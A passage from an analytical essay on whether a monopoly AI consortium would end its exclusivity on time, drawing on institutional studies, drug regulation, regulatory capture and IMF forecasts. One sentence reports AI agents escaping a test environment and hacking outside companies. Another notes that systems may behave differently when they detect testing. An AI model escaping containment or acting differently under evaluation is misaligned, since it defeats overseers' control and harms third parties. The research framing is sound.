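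Some organisations keep running after they stop achieving anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 international economic organisations year by year between 1948 and 2013. An organisation was alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much with one another as their size, distance and shared history would predict. It was a "zombie" if it still met but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if it was inactive. Organisations were alive in about 52 per cent of the yearly observations, zombies in 38 per cent and dead in 10 per cent.

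The trade test is rough, because members may trade little for reasons that no secretariat can change. But the idea of a zombie still fits the consortium well. A zombie trade organisation wastes some money but leaves its members free to trade, whereas a zombie consortium would do no useful safety research while the ban on everyone else remained in force.

### Whether the staff are the reason

Debre and Dijkstra offer the best statistical evidence that staff matter to an organisation's survival. They sampled 150 international organisations from 1815 to 2014, balanced by region and subject, and added a few prominent ones the draw had missed. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation, 9 had merged into an existing one and 89 still existed. They then tested whether wars between members, falling incomes, flexible treaties or the size of the secretariat predicted death.

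Size was the clearest predictor of survival. An organisation with more than 50 staff had between about a tenth and a quarter of a smaller one's yearly risk of death, depending on the statistical model. Only four large organisations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council Comecon, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. The Second World War ended the League, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc ended Comecon. Flexible treaty terms had little effect, but Debre and Dijkstra grouped sunset clauses with amendment procedures, so their result does not isolate the effect of sunset clauses.

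A cynical explanation for why size protects organisations is that their staff have too much to lose. Debre and Dijkstra cite the political economist Susan Strange, who thought international officials would fight to keep their organisations alive, partly to protect their generous pensions. They also give the example of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. When the United States stopped funding it in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to pay more, and it survived.

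Even this example has an innocent explanation, because the refugees still needed schools and clinics. Governments tend to give large staffs to organisations they value, and they also keep the organisations they value, so organisations with larger staffs would be more likely to survive even if their officials did nothing to protect them. NATO outlived the Soviet Union partly because its members did not want to give up such an elaborate organisation when the future was uncertain. Officials may also keep an organisation alive by helping governments reach agreements, which is their job. Debre and Dijkstra leave the causal question open.

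Another reason for doubt is that Debre and Dijkstra mostly used staff numbers from each organisation's last year in their data. A failing organisation may lose staff before it closes, so its small size could be a result of its decline rather than the cause. Debre and Dijkstra checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations had crossed the 50-staff threshold, so this probably does not explain the whole result. But they lacked exact figures for 50 of the 150 organisations, and the gaps were most common among those that had failed.

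Staff growth raises the same difficulty. In *Staff growth in international organizations* (2007), Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu examined 27 organisations between 1950 and 2001 to see whether their staffs grew because they had more work or because nobody was controlling them. They found that staffs grew partly because organisations with more members employ more people. Their results were also consistent with a principal-agent problem, in which governments have too little reason to watch an organisation whose costs they share. If one country paid most of a consortium's costs, it would have more reason to watch them. The more serious problem would be that outsiders might not be able to tell a real increase in safety work from a padded payroll.

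Gray also found that organisations were more likely to be alive, and less likely to be zombies, when their secretariats had real autonomy and sat in cities where talented people wanted to live. This complicates the cynical view that useless organisations survive mainly because their staff want to keep their jobs. If that were so, one might expect the strongest secretariats to produce the most zombies. Gray mentions this motive only as a possible explanation for future research.

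An organisation can also survive by finding new work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade after its founding in 1975, and in 1990 moved into peacekeeping, where Gray reports that it became widely respected. This would be more dangerous in a consortium. Suppose the founders gave it exclusivity because people might lose control of advanced AI. Once it had largely solved that problem, its staff could cite cyberattacks, then unemployment, then propaganda as reasons to keep the monopoly. These problems might be real, but they would not necessarily require a monopoly.

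None of these studies tracks whether a legal privilege survives. An organisation can outlast its monopoly, as the small intergovernmental body left over from Intelsat did, and a monopoly can pass to a new organisation. The statistics therefore show only that organisations can end, that large international ones are hard to abolish, and that plans to make them temporary sometimes work. Evidence from bodies whose own task had an end is more relevant.

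### The smallpox programme

The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Commissions of outside experts, not the programme's own staff, certified its success. *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), the official history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, describes how the commissions visited countries, examined the records and went into the field to look for cases the programme had missed. A country had to go at least two years without a case, with good surveillance, before a commission could certify it. Brazil, for example, had its last case in April 1971, and a commission certified South America in August 1973.

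A Global Commission then reviewed the whole world and declared eradication on 9 December 1979, about six weeks after the two-year period following the Somali case ended. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, accepted the finding in May 1980. WHO had also offered 1,000 dollars to anyone who reported a confirmed case, which gave outsiders a reason to prove the organisation wrong.

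The campaign's leaders and staff were mostly tempted to declare success too early. The leaders would become famous by announcing it, and many of the staff could expect other work in public health, so they had little to gain from delay. The commissions guarded against a premature claim, which would correspond to a consortium ending its monopoly too early. They were not designed for a programme that refused to call them in.

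The claim that smallpox had been eradicated was also unusually easy to test. One confirmed case anywhere would have disproved it, and two years was long enough to reveal hidden chains of infection. Nobody knows how long an AI system has to behave well before people can trust it, and a system that recognises when it is being tested may behave differently afterwards. A commission on AI would also need the consortium's models and computers to run its own tests, whereas a smallpox commission could visit villages and examine people's faces. And WHO appointed the smallpox commissioners, so even this procedure depended on WHO choosing its own critics honestly.

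One part of the task, destroying the last stocks of smallpox virus, was never finished. By 1984 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, still held the virus. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set June 1999 as the date for destroying these stocks. It postponed the destruction in 1999, and later assemblies did not set a new date. The two governments wanted more research into vaccines and treatments in case somebody used smallpox as a weapon. That may have been good judgement, but the countries that found further reasons to keep the stocks were also the only ones that held them.

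### The Yugoslavia tribunal

The UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993. In 2003 it asked the tribunal to finish its investigations by the end of 2004, its trials by the end of 2008 and everything else in 2010. The tribunal closed on 31 December 2017, seven years late.

Late arrests, not the wishes of the staff, caused much of the delay. Serbian authorities arrested Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, in July 2008, and his general, Ratko Mladić, in May 2011, after the final target date had passed. They arrested the last fugitive, Goran Hadžić, two months later. Closing on time would have meant leaving some of the most important cases to another court or letting men who had hidden long enough escape trial.

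Some cases took many years even when the defendants were not fugitives. Jadranko Prlić and five other Bosnian Croat leaders surrendered in April 2004. Their trial began in 2006, the judgement came in 2013, and the appeal lasted until November 2017. The judges and lawyers had secure work and perhaps little reason to hurry, but the case had six defendants and covered many crimes in many places, so its length is weak evidence that the court acted out of self-interest.

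The staff's behaviour is some evidence against Niskanen's theory. As closure approached, the tribunal's presidents complained to the Security Council that experienced people were leaving for secure jobs elsewhere, which slowed the remaining cases. Individual employees could protect their careers better by leaving than by keeping the tribunal open. Similarly, once a consortium's monopoly looked likely to end, its best safety researchers could leave for future competitors before the final tests were finished. Money for an orderly wind-down could reduce this problem.

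The tribunal also had a list of cases that it could not keep extending. It indicted 161 people, and after the deadline for investigations it could not open new cases to keep its staff busy or protect its budget. It shortened its own work by sending 13 of the accused to national courts. The Security Council required progress reports every six months, and anyone could count the remaining defendants. A consortium's list of dangers would have no fixed limit, because the same people would decide what belongs on it and work through it.

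### The Civil Aeronautics Board

In the late 1970s, the leaders of the Civil Aeronautics Board helped Congress abolish it, although by Niskanen's reasoning they should have defended it. Since before the Second World War, the board had decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and in four decades it had not let a single new company become a major national carrier.

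Derthick and Quirk studied this episode in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985). John Robson, who became chairman in 1975, came to support reform, and the economist Alfred Kahn, who followed him in 1977, pushed it much further. Under Kahn, the Board used its existing powers to allow lower fares and easier entry to routes before Congress changed the law. The public therefore experienced some competition early, and the airlines' resistance weakened because they began to prefer a clear new law to a regulator whose next decision they could not predict. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. The Act ended the Board's control of routes at the end of 1981 and of fares a year later, and closed the Board at the start of 1985.

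Derthick and Quirk emphasise the role of ideas. Economists of different political views agreed that the regulation was harmful, and politicians from Gerald Ford to Edward Kennedy took up deregulation. Ford and Jimmy Carter then appointed chairmen who were open to it. Kahn had a university career before the Board and could return to one afterwards, so abolishing it did him little harm and greatly improved his reputation. The case therefore shows that the interests of an organisation and its chairman can conflict, and that whoever appoints the chairman can make use of this. It does not show that officials ignore self-interest.

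The reformers could also compare the regulated airlines with those that flew only within California or Texas, which the Board did not control. These airlines charged much less on similar routes, and Senate hearings in 1975 made the difference widely known. A ban on rival AI laboratories would remove this kind of independent information.

Mistakes would also have done little harm. The Board could have withdrawn a new discount fare if it had gone badly, and an airline's failure would not have endangered the world. H in the earlier model was therefore small, so Kahn could open the market a little, watch what happened and open it further. A consortium could also raise its computing threshold gradually, but it might be unable to take back a model that others had built under the higher limit.

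The three bodies differed in who could end their work. WHO gave the finding to outside experts and the final vote to its members. The Security Council gave the tribunal target dates and left it to finish its cases. Congress set the date of the Board's closure, and the Board could not extend it. Only the tribunal, whose closure depended on completing its own work, closed late. This is suggestive at best, because there is only one example of each arrangement and Mladić was in hiding until 2011.

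They also differed in what the people in charge stood to lose. WHO continued after smallpox was eradicated, and Kahn had a profession to return to. The tribunal's staff were going to lose their jobs, and many responded by leaving. The director of an AI consortium would give up the most powerful computers in the world and the only legal place to do the most advanced work, and might not consider a professorship an adequate substitute.

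## Prestige, careers and blame among leaders and staff

The director would depend on other people to judge whether the monopoly could end. Senior scientists would interpret the safety tests, ordinary researchers would run them, and administrators would handle security, inspections and contracts. Each group would gain and lose different things when the ban ended.

| Group | Reasons to want a late opening | Reasons to want an early opening | Likely leaning |
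|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Runs the only laboratory of its kind and would take the blame for a disaster | Fame for finishing the job, and perhaps shares if the consortium became a private company | Late |
| Senior scientists | Sole access to the best systems | Could found or lead a competitor | Divided |
| Ordinary researchers | Access to the best systems | Higher pay and less secrecy | Early |
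| Administrators | Jobs and budgets depend on the monopoly | Few | Late |

These leanings are guesses based on incentives, and individuals would vary a good deal. For example, a senior scientist close to retirement has less to gain from a start-up than a 35-year-old. Ordinary researchers would have the least say in the final certificate but would produce much of the evidence for it.

### Sole access to the best systems

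Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to attract the world's best researchers through "exclusive resource access, cutting-edge research, reputation, and funding". Ending the monopoly would end the exclusive access at once and might gradually weaken the other three attractions. Researchers who joined for computing resources they couldn't get elsewhere would lose the most, and a laboratory that recruits on this basis will end up with many of them. Researchers who preferred open discussion or a stake in a company would tend not to join.

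The proposal compares MAGIC with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. Both lack rivals because such facilities are so expensive. No law stops another group of countries from building a bigger collider, and they would not need anyone at CERN to certify that they may. CERN is therefore evidence that unique equipment attracts scientists, but it offers little evidence of how they would judge the end of a legal monopoly.

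Secrecy would affect early-career and established researchers differently. Outsiders would see little of MAGIC's research, so they would know most of its researchers mainly by where they worked. A senior scientist with many earlier publications could accept that, and would enjoy a post at the only laboratory of its kind more than a post at one of six. A researcher who had spent five years on secret work straight after a doctorate would have very little public work to show, and might want the monopoly to end to start building a reputation.

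### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

Suppose the consortium certifies that opening is safe, and a year later a newly legal company loses control of a model. Investigators would start with the certificate and the people who signed it. If the consortium instead waits three years too long, a medicine that a competitor would have discovered arrives three years late. Patients die in the meantime, but their families cannot know that an earlier opening would have saved their relatives.

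The best evidence on this asymmetry comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. In Carpenter's model, a drug agency guards its reputation because a good one wins public support, wider powers and good recruits. Carpenter mentions the view that the FDA gained much of its discretion in a 1962 law because it had not approved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. A consortium could hardly earn credit this way, because if the whole world obeyed its ban, the forbidden technology could not go visibly wrong elsewhere and show that the ban was right.

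The harm from waiting is harder to see. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter said that companies sometimes abandon a promising drug partway through trials because they expect the FDA to refuse it, and that the news rarely reports this. *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review in Issues in Science and Technology of Carpenter's book on the agency, goes further, describing officials who delay or reject anything that makes them vaguely uneasy, from fat substitutes to prosthetic joints. These examples do not establish the officials' motive, since some of the products may have deserved more scrutiny.

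Victims of delay do sometimes know what they are waiting for. People with a fatal disease, for example, can follow a particular drug through its trials and campaign for it. In an earlier statistical study, Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed a drug faster when the richest organisation representing patients with the disease had more money, and when the disease received more media coverage. Which party controlled Congress or the presidency made no apparent difference. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes some critics accusing the FDA of letting unsafe drugs through and others accusing it of slowing innovation.

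An AI consortium would probably hear less from the public, because hardly anyone could name the cure or product that the ban was holding back. Most of the complaints might come from companies waiting to enter the market, which would know exactly what they were losing. The director could dismiss their complaints as self-interested.

Officials may also come to fear blame for being late. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The agency had six months to review drugs that promised a significant advance and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. It risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed too many of these deadlines.

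*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Once review deadlines applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and the approval rate fell steeply after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992.

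Carpenter and colleagues then tracked 337 of the newer drugs after approval. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's strongest safety warning, and about 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. They suggest that outsiders notice a missed deadline immediately, whereas the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and emerge slowly.

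The finding that approvals bunch before deadlines is more secure than the finding that the bunching harmed patients, which is disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the safety analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that the data contained clear errors. One possible confounder is how hard a drug is to assess, since a difficult drug might take reviewers up to the deadline and also cause more safety problems later, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter had corrected a related study in 2008 after the FDA found mistakes in it. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he stood by its conclusion and said that the agency's own records had errors too.

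The earlier worked example can show how the two kinds of blame interact. A certifier with no private stake opens in year 4, and a director who also fears a personal loss of 90 from a disaster opens in year 5. If the treaty also imposes a personal penalty of 30 for missing a deadline in year 2, the director opens in year 2, when the chance of disaster is still one in five. The penalty was meant to correct one year of excess caution, but it would make the director open two years too early, because the penalty for waiting is certain and immediate while the blame for a disaster is only a risk.

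Ordinary researchers have much less to fear, because few investigators would trace a global disaster to one person's test. They can also easily protect themselves by writing a memo that lists everything that might go wrong. They will look prudent if the director heeds the memo, and can prove they warned everyone if the director ignores it and disaster follows. Researchers who privately want an early opening might therefore still write many warnings, and each one would make it riskier for the director to approve the opening.

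### Non-compete clauses and the date of opening

Hausenloy and colleagues want non-compete clauses to stop MAGIC's scientists from working on similar AI projects after they leave. While the monopoly lasts, these clauses add fairly little, because the ban already forbids everyone else to work above the threshold. They mainly stop former staff from using what they know to build models just below it. The clauses would matter far more after the monopoly ends, when competitors could legally hire these scientists, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify how long they would last.

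If the restrictions on joining or founding a competitor expired at opening, every researcher could do so on the same day. Suppose a researcher earns 300,000 dollars a year at the consortium and could earn 2 million at a new company. Opening one year earlier would be worth 1.7 million dollars to that researcher, or more than five years' salary at the consortium. A senior scientist planning to found a company could gain much more, and would also have a say in the certificate.

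A clause that ran for a fixed period after departure would instead encourage staff to leave early. If it lasted two years and staff expected opening in 2034, the most ambitious would resign in 2032 to be free on the first day. They could no longer influence the certificate, but the consortium would lose them just before the final tests, much as the Yugoslavia tribunal lost experienced people before it closed.

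Permanent clauses would remove the prospect of a better job, which is the main reason for haste. The scientists would still lose their exclusive access at opening and get nothing in return, so more of them would lean towards delay. The new companies would also lack the people who knew most about controlling dangerous models, which would make opening less safe.

### What future employers reward

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a public body and the firms its decisions affect. Officials who hope for a job in industry might go easy on a future employer, or they might be strict to show their ability. Two careful American studies found evidence for opposite effects.

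In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied examiners at the US patent office, many of whom leave for law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. They linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

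Examiners who left for such firms granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firm that later hired them than to other firms. They were also more generous to other potential employers in the same postcode as that firm. The patents they granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a sign that the inventions were less important.

Tabakovic and Wollmann offer several pieces of evidence against the explanations that examiners simply liked these firms or that the firms submitted better applications. The patent office distributes applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not pick a favoured firm's easy cases. The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also lenient towards firms near the university where they had studied, an area where they were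 more likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office were not. An examiner can be generous without anyone explicitly offering a job in return.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. They followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent left for private law firms. To measure how tough the lawyers had been, deHaan and colleagues recorded the damages, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

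SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won higher damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ clearly from them. The pattern was stronger among those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined firms with a typical amount of such work, those who joined firms in the top quarter had won 28 per cent higher damages, and the SEC was 7.4 per cent more likely to have charged the chief executive in their cases. There were also some signs of leniency, for instance among lawyers who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

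One reason for the disagreement is that the two kinds of employer want different things. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner grants its applications. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how the SEC wins cases, and an SEC lawyer can show that knowledge by winning them.

Junior examiners also have more freedom than SEC staff. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's approval of a junior examiner's decision as mostly a "rubber stamp". At the SEC, according to *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019), staff work closely together and several levels of management review their work, which leaves little room for personal favours. Cox and Thomas worry more about the agency's leaders, who set the agenda and shape how everyone else thinks about its aims.

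The studies also make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms, whereas deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers with one another. Comparing lawyers might miss one who was tough in general but gentle with a prospective employer. deHaan and colleagues also had no data on companies that the SEC investigated but never charged, where a favour would be easiest to hide. Both findings may therefore be correct.

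A certificate for opening is not much like either case. An examiner can do a favour for one firm, but opening would let in every competitor at once, so no single company would have much reason to reward a scientist for it. Case-by-case permission to exceed the computing threshold, as in MacAskill's draft treaty, is more like a patent because it benefits one applicant, so the revolving door is probably more dangerous there than in the decision to open. Companies that had to prove their own models safe after opening might also prefer to hire scientists with a reputation for rigour.

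If several teams checked every test result, an ordinary researcher who wanted to leave could do little to influence the certificate. The leaders could influence it much more, by choosing which tests to run and what result counted as a pass. Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before joining an affected firm, might weaken the temptation, but Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that they can also deter talented people from becoming officials.

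### What AI laboratory staff have done

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week. Employees had expected to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about 86 billion dollars, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

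The share sale gave many employees a strong financial reason to sign. They also had other reasons, including loyalty to Altman, anger at a board that had explained little, and fear of staying behind in a company that everyone else had left. We can't tell from the letter how much each motive mattered. Comparing employees who had shares to sell with recent recruits who had none might help a little, but more than nine in ten employees signed, which leaves little variation to study.

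The episode is better evidence of how much power staff can have. The employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft was ready to hire them. A consortium's researchers could not make that threat while the ban left them nowhere else to do the same work legally. They could make it once opening was close, and a director who tried to postpone opening might then lose the people needed for the last safety tests.

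In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

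Two weeks before the statement, Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars, and that some would be billionaires. People who profit from fast progress are more believable when they ask for a way to slow it down, so the statement is some evidence that the signatories' concern was sincere.

The statement is fairly weak evidence, because the signatories gave up little by signing it. They asked for tools and did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Most were not defying their employers either. OpenAI, in a response quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepted that the world might one day need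 to pace AI development. A slowdown that bound every company could even benefit the companies already in the lead by holding back their challengers.

A copy of the list saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared for their careers, while others may have wanted to avoid attention. The list does not show how many colleagues read the statement and decided not to sign.

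The July signatories were asking to slow a race they were still in. A consortium's researchers would have no race to fear until its monopoly ended, and many would then have a better job waiting. If their non-compete clauses expired at that point, each year of caution would cost them a specific sum of money, which was not true of anyone who signed in July.

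## Revenue, lobbying and pressure from member states

Like researchers hoping for better jobs, some companies and possibly the member states would have a financial interest in when the monopoly ends. Some companies would be building the consortium's systems under contract, others would be waiting for permission to compete with it, and the member states might be sharing its profits. Theories of regulatory capture explain how such parties can influence a public body's decisions in their own favour.

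### Small groups with large stakes

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Quote of the Day*, 2018). His student Peltzman explained the reasoning in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Voters have to spend time finding out how a decision affects them, and people with little to lose won't bother. A group also has to organise, pay for campaigns and stop its members from leaving the work to one another, which gets harder as the group grows. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake therefore tends to beat a large group whose members each have little at stake.

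Suppose exclusivity is worth 5 billion dollars a year to each of two contractors, and costs a billion other people 30 dollars a year each because products are more expensive or unavailable. The public loses three times as much as the contractors gain. But hardly anyone will study AI policy to save 30 dollars, while each contractor could afford a large lobbying office in every member state's capital.

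The companies shut out of the market complicate this. They are also few and rich, and they want the opposite. Peltzman's extension of Stigler's theory deals with such rivalry. His regulator wants the largest possible political majority, M, where

M = nf − (N − n)h.

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number in the favoured group, f is the probability that a member of that group supports the regulator, and h is the probability that anyone else opposes it. Each further favour to the group raises f by less than the last, while each further burden on everyone else raises h by more. The regulator stops when the next favour would lose it as much support as it gained, even though the favoured group still wants more.

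For example, suppose five successive years of exclusivity would win the member governments 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points of support from contractors, and lose them 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points among excluded firms. The governments would grant three years, although the contractors want all five. If the excluded firms organised better and doubled those losses, the governments would grant only two.

Peltzman also showed that a regulator can gain by dividing the losing side. A consortium could do this by approving large training runs for the two or three most vocal excluded companies, since MacAskill's draft treaty allows case-by-case approval. The campaign to end the monopoly would lose its richest members, and the approved companies would have a new reason to keep everyone else out.

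Peltzman's model fits the member governments better than it fits the consortium's director, who faces no election. It also has no general result about who wins. Looking back after fifty years, Peltzman wrote that Stigler's lasting influence came more from how he framed the question than from his specific answer (reported in Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022).

### Capture through hidden information

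In *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole attributed regulatory capture to regulators knowing things that the politicians overseeing them do not. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to discover a company's true costs, and the agency can hide evidence but not invent it. If the agency reports that costs are low, the legislature pays the company less, so the company will pay the agency to keep quiet.

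Suppose a test result brings the end of the monopoly closer, and hiding it would be worth 100 million dollars to a contractor. If the contractor must spend two dollars on secret favours to give an official one dollar's worth of benefit, it can offer the official at most 50 million. The member states could pay the official that much for an honest report, or they could cut the contractor's profits so that it gains less from silence. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the risk of capture is a reason to cut such profits, even though this weakens the contractor's incentive to keep its costs down.

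The favour can be the prospect of a job rather than a bribe. In De Chiara's model of the revolving door, a company that visibly hires former regulators signals to current ones that it rewards leniency.

Excluded firms would also have a reason to hide bad test results, which would postpone their entry, but they would be less able to do so because they would rarely know that such results existed. Under MacAskill's draft, one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would build the AI. These contractors would see most of the evidence before the member states did, and might help to write the tests. They would therefore probably have more influence than the excluded firms, and would mostly use it to favour late opening. A contractor that expected to lose the next contract could quickly start to favour early opening instead.

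### What would prove capture

Almost any decision can be made to look like the result of capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) therefore sets three conditions for using the term. First, the accuser must give an account of what the public interest requires that others could show to be wrong. Second, the policy must have shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Third, the industry must have intended the shift, not merely benefited from it, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

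One example is a letter that Richard Olney, a lawyer and future US attorney general, wrote to a railway president in 1892. Olney advised against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

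Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would gain from abolishing the regulation or completely replacing it. If contractors won six extra months of exclusivity after five useful years, the capture would be weak, and the members should repair the consortium. If they kept the monopoly going for ten years after the danger had passed, the capture would probably be strong.

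The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition "exceptionally demanding", because people rarely agree on what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss say that the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose chairmen later helped to abolish it, probably comes closest to meeting the definition. Capture would be even harder to prove in a secretive consortium, since few outsiders could learn who had asked whom for what. The standard is a good one for accusations, but governments that waited for that much proof before taking precautions would probably wait too long.

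### Political pressure on IMF forecasts

A certificate of safety would look like a technical finding, but that might not protect it from politics. Some of the best evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and forecasts its members' economies. Its staff start with a statistical model and then use their judgement to adjust the results. During the period that the main study covers, the United States had about 17 per cent of the votes, enough to block major decisions.

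Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, compared forecasts with outcomes for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. They used the forecasts that the IMF made each autumn for the following year, because a longer horizon leaves more room for judgement. They tested whether the errors depended on factors such as how often a country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly, whether it had an election coming up, and how much it owed the IMF.

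As elections approached, inflation forecasts were too high for countries that usually voted against the United States and too low for those that usually voted with it. A low forecast makes a government look better. Kenya voted with the United States 21 per cent of the time. Before its 2002 election, these political factors alone implied a forecast 2.7 percentage points too high. The actual forecast was 3 points too high, in a year when inflation was 2 per cent. France voted with the United States 54 per cent of the time. The same factors implied a forecast for 2001 that was 1.8 points too low, and the actual forecast was 0.7 points too low.

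The IMF forecast lower inflation for countries that owed a larger share of its outstanding loans, though this pattern appeared under only one of the two main statistical methods. Dreher and colleagues call this defensive forecasting, in which a lender's forecasts make its past loans look sound. A consortium would have a similar motive to defend its earlier safety decisions.

The results for economic growth were weaker. Countries friendly with the United States got more optimistic growth forecasts in the full sample, but the effect reversed in one test that left out the riskiest countries. Neither the size of a country's economy nor a temporary seat on the UN Security Council made a consistent difference. Political factors also did little to explain some large errors, such as a 2003 inflation forecast for Argentina that was 34.6 points too high.

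Dreher and colleagues accept that they cannot show anyone deliberately changed a particular forecast. They infer deliberate changes from the pattern of errors, since honest ones should cancel out. The statistical model's projections before staff adjusted them would be much better evidence.

In *Global horse trading*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) used data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the Security Council were more likely to take part in IMF loan programmes. They also found some evidence that these members' loans came with fewer conditions. Dreher, Lang and colleagues then looked at how countries voted in the Council between 1960 and 2015. Allies of the United States that voted with it received more American aid. Less close countries that voted with it received IMF loans, and countries that voted against it received neither. A large shareholder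 can apparently use an international body to grant favours it would rather not grant in its own name.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the organisation from within, gave a more favourable account in 2014. It found that the IMF's short-term forecasts were about as accurate as those of private forecasters, and that the IMF had overestimated growth mainly during recessions and crises. It also found that most forecasts attached to loan programmes were unbiased, and that the evidence of general optimism depended heavily on which countries and years were examined.

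The exception was the high-profile cases in which a country borrowed far more than usual. Forecasts for these loans, which made up over 80 per cent of the money that the IMF paid out, tended to be too optimistic. The bias usually shrank or reversed at the first review, about three months into the programme. This could be a sign of pressure to get the loan approved. But the largest loans also go to countries in the worst crises, which are hard to forecast, and the forecasts assume that the government will carry out the agreed reforms. Opening AI development would be more like one of these cases than a routine forecast, and a review three months later might come too late to undo it.

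A later evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office covered 38 exceptionally large loan arrangements from 2002 to 2023. *New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over-optimism* (2025), by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group critical of the IMF, quotes the evaluation's finding that ad hoc decisions had exposed the IMF to "political pressure" to lend even when success was unlikely. The article's main example is the IMF's 2018 agreement to lend Argentina $57 billion despite doubts that it could repay.

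Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, replied in her *Statement by the Managing Director* (2024) that the policy on such loans had reduced discretion. She supported the evaluators' five recommendations, three with qualifications, but warned that mechanical rules could give "a false sense of comfort" or raise too many false alarms. The IMF's executive directors also thought the policy had generally balanced rules and flexibility well, according to *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024).

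Georgieva has a point. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the formal analyses of whether a country can carry its debts raise false alarms in about a third of cases and miss crises in about a third, so the staff have good reason to overrule them sometimes. But the staff often don't explain their judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether they were correcting the analysis or doing the country a favour. Tests of AI safety are unlikely to be more reliable than tests of debt, so a consortium would need to use judgement too.

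### Doing Business and the World Bank's capital

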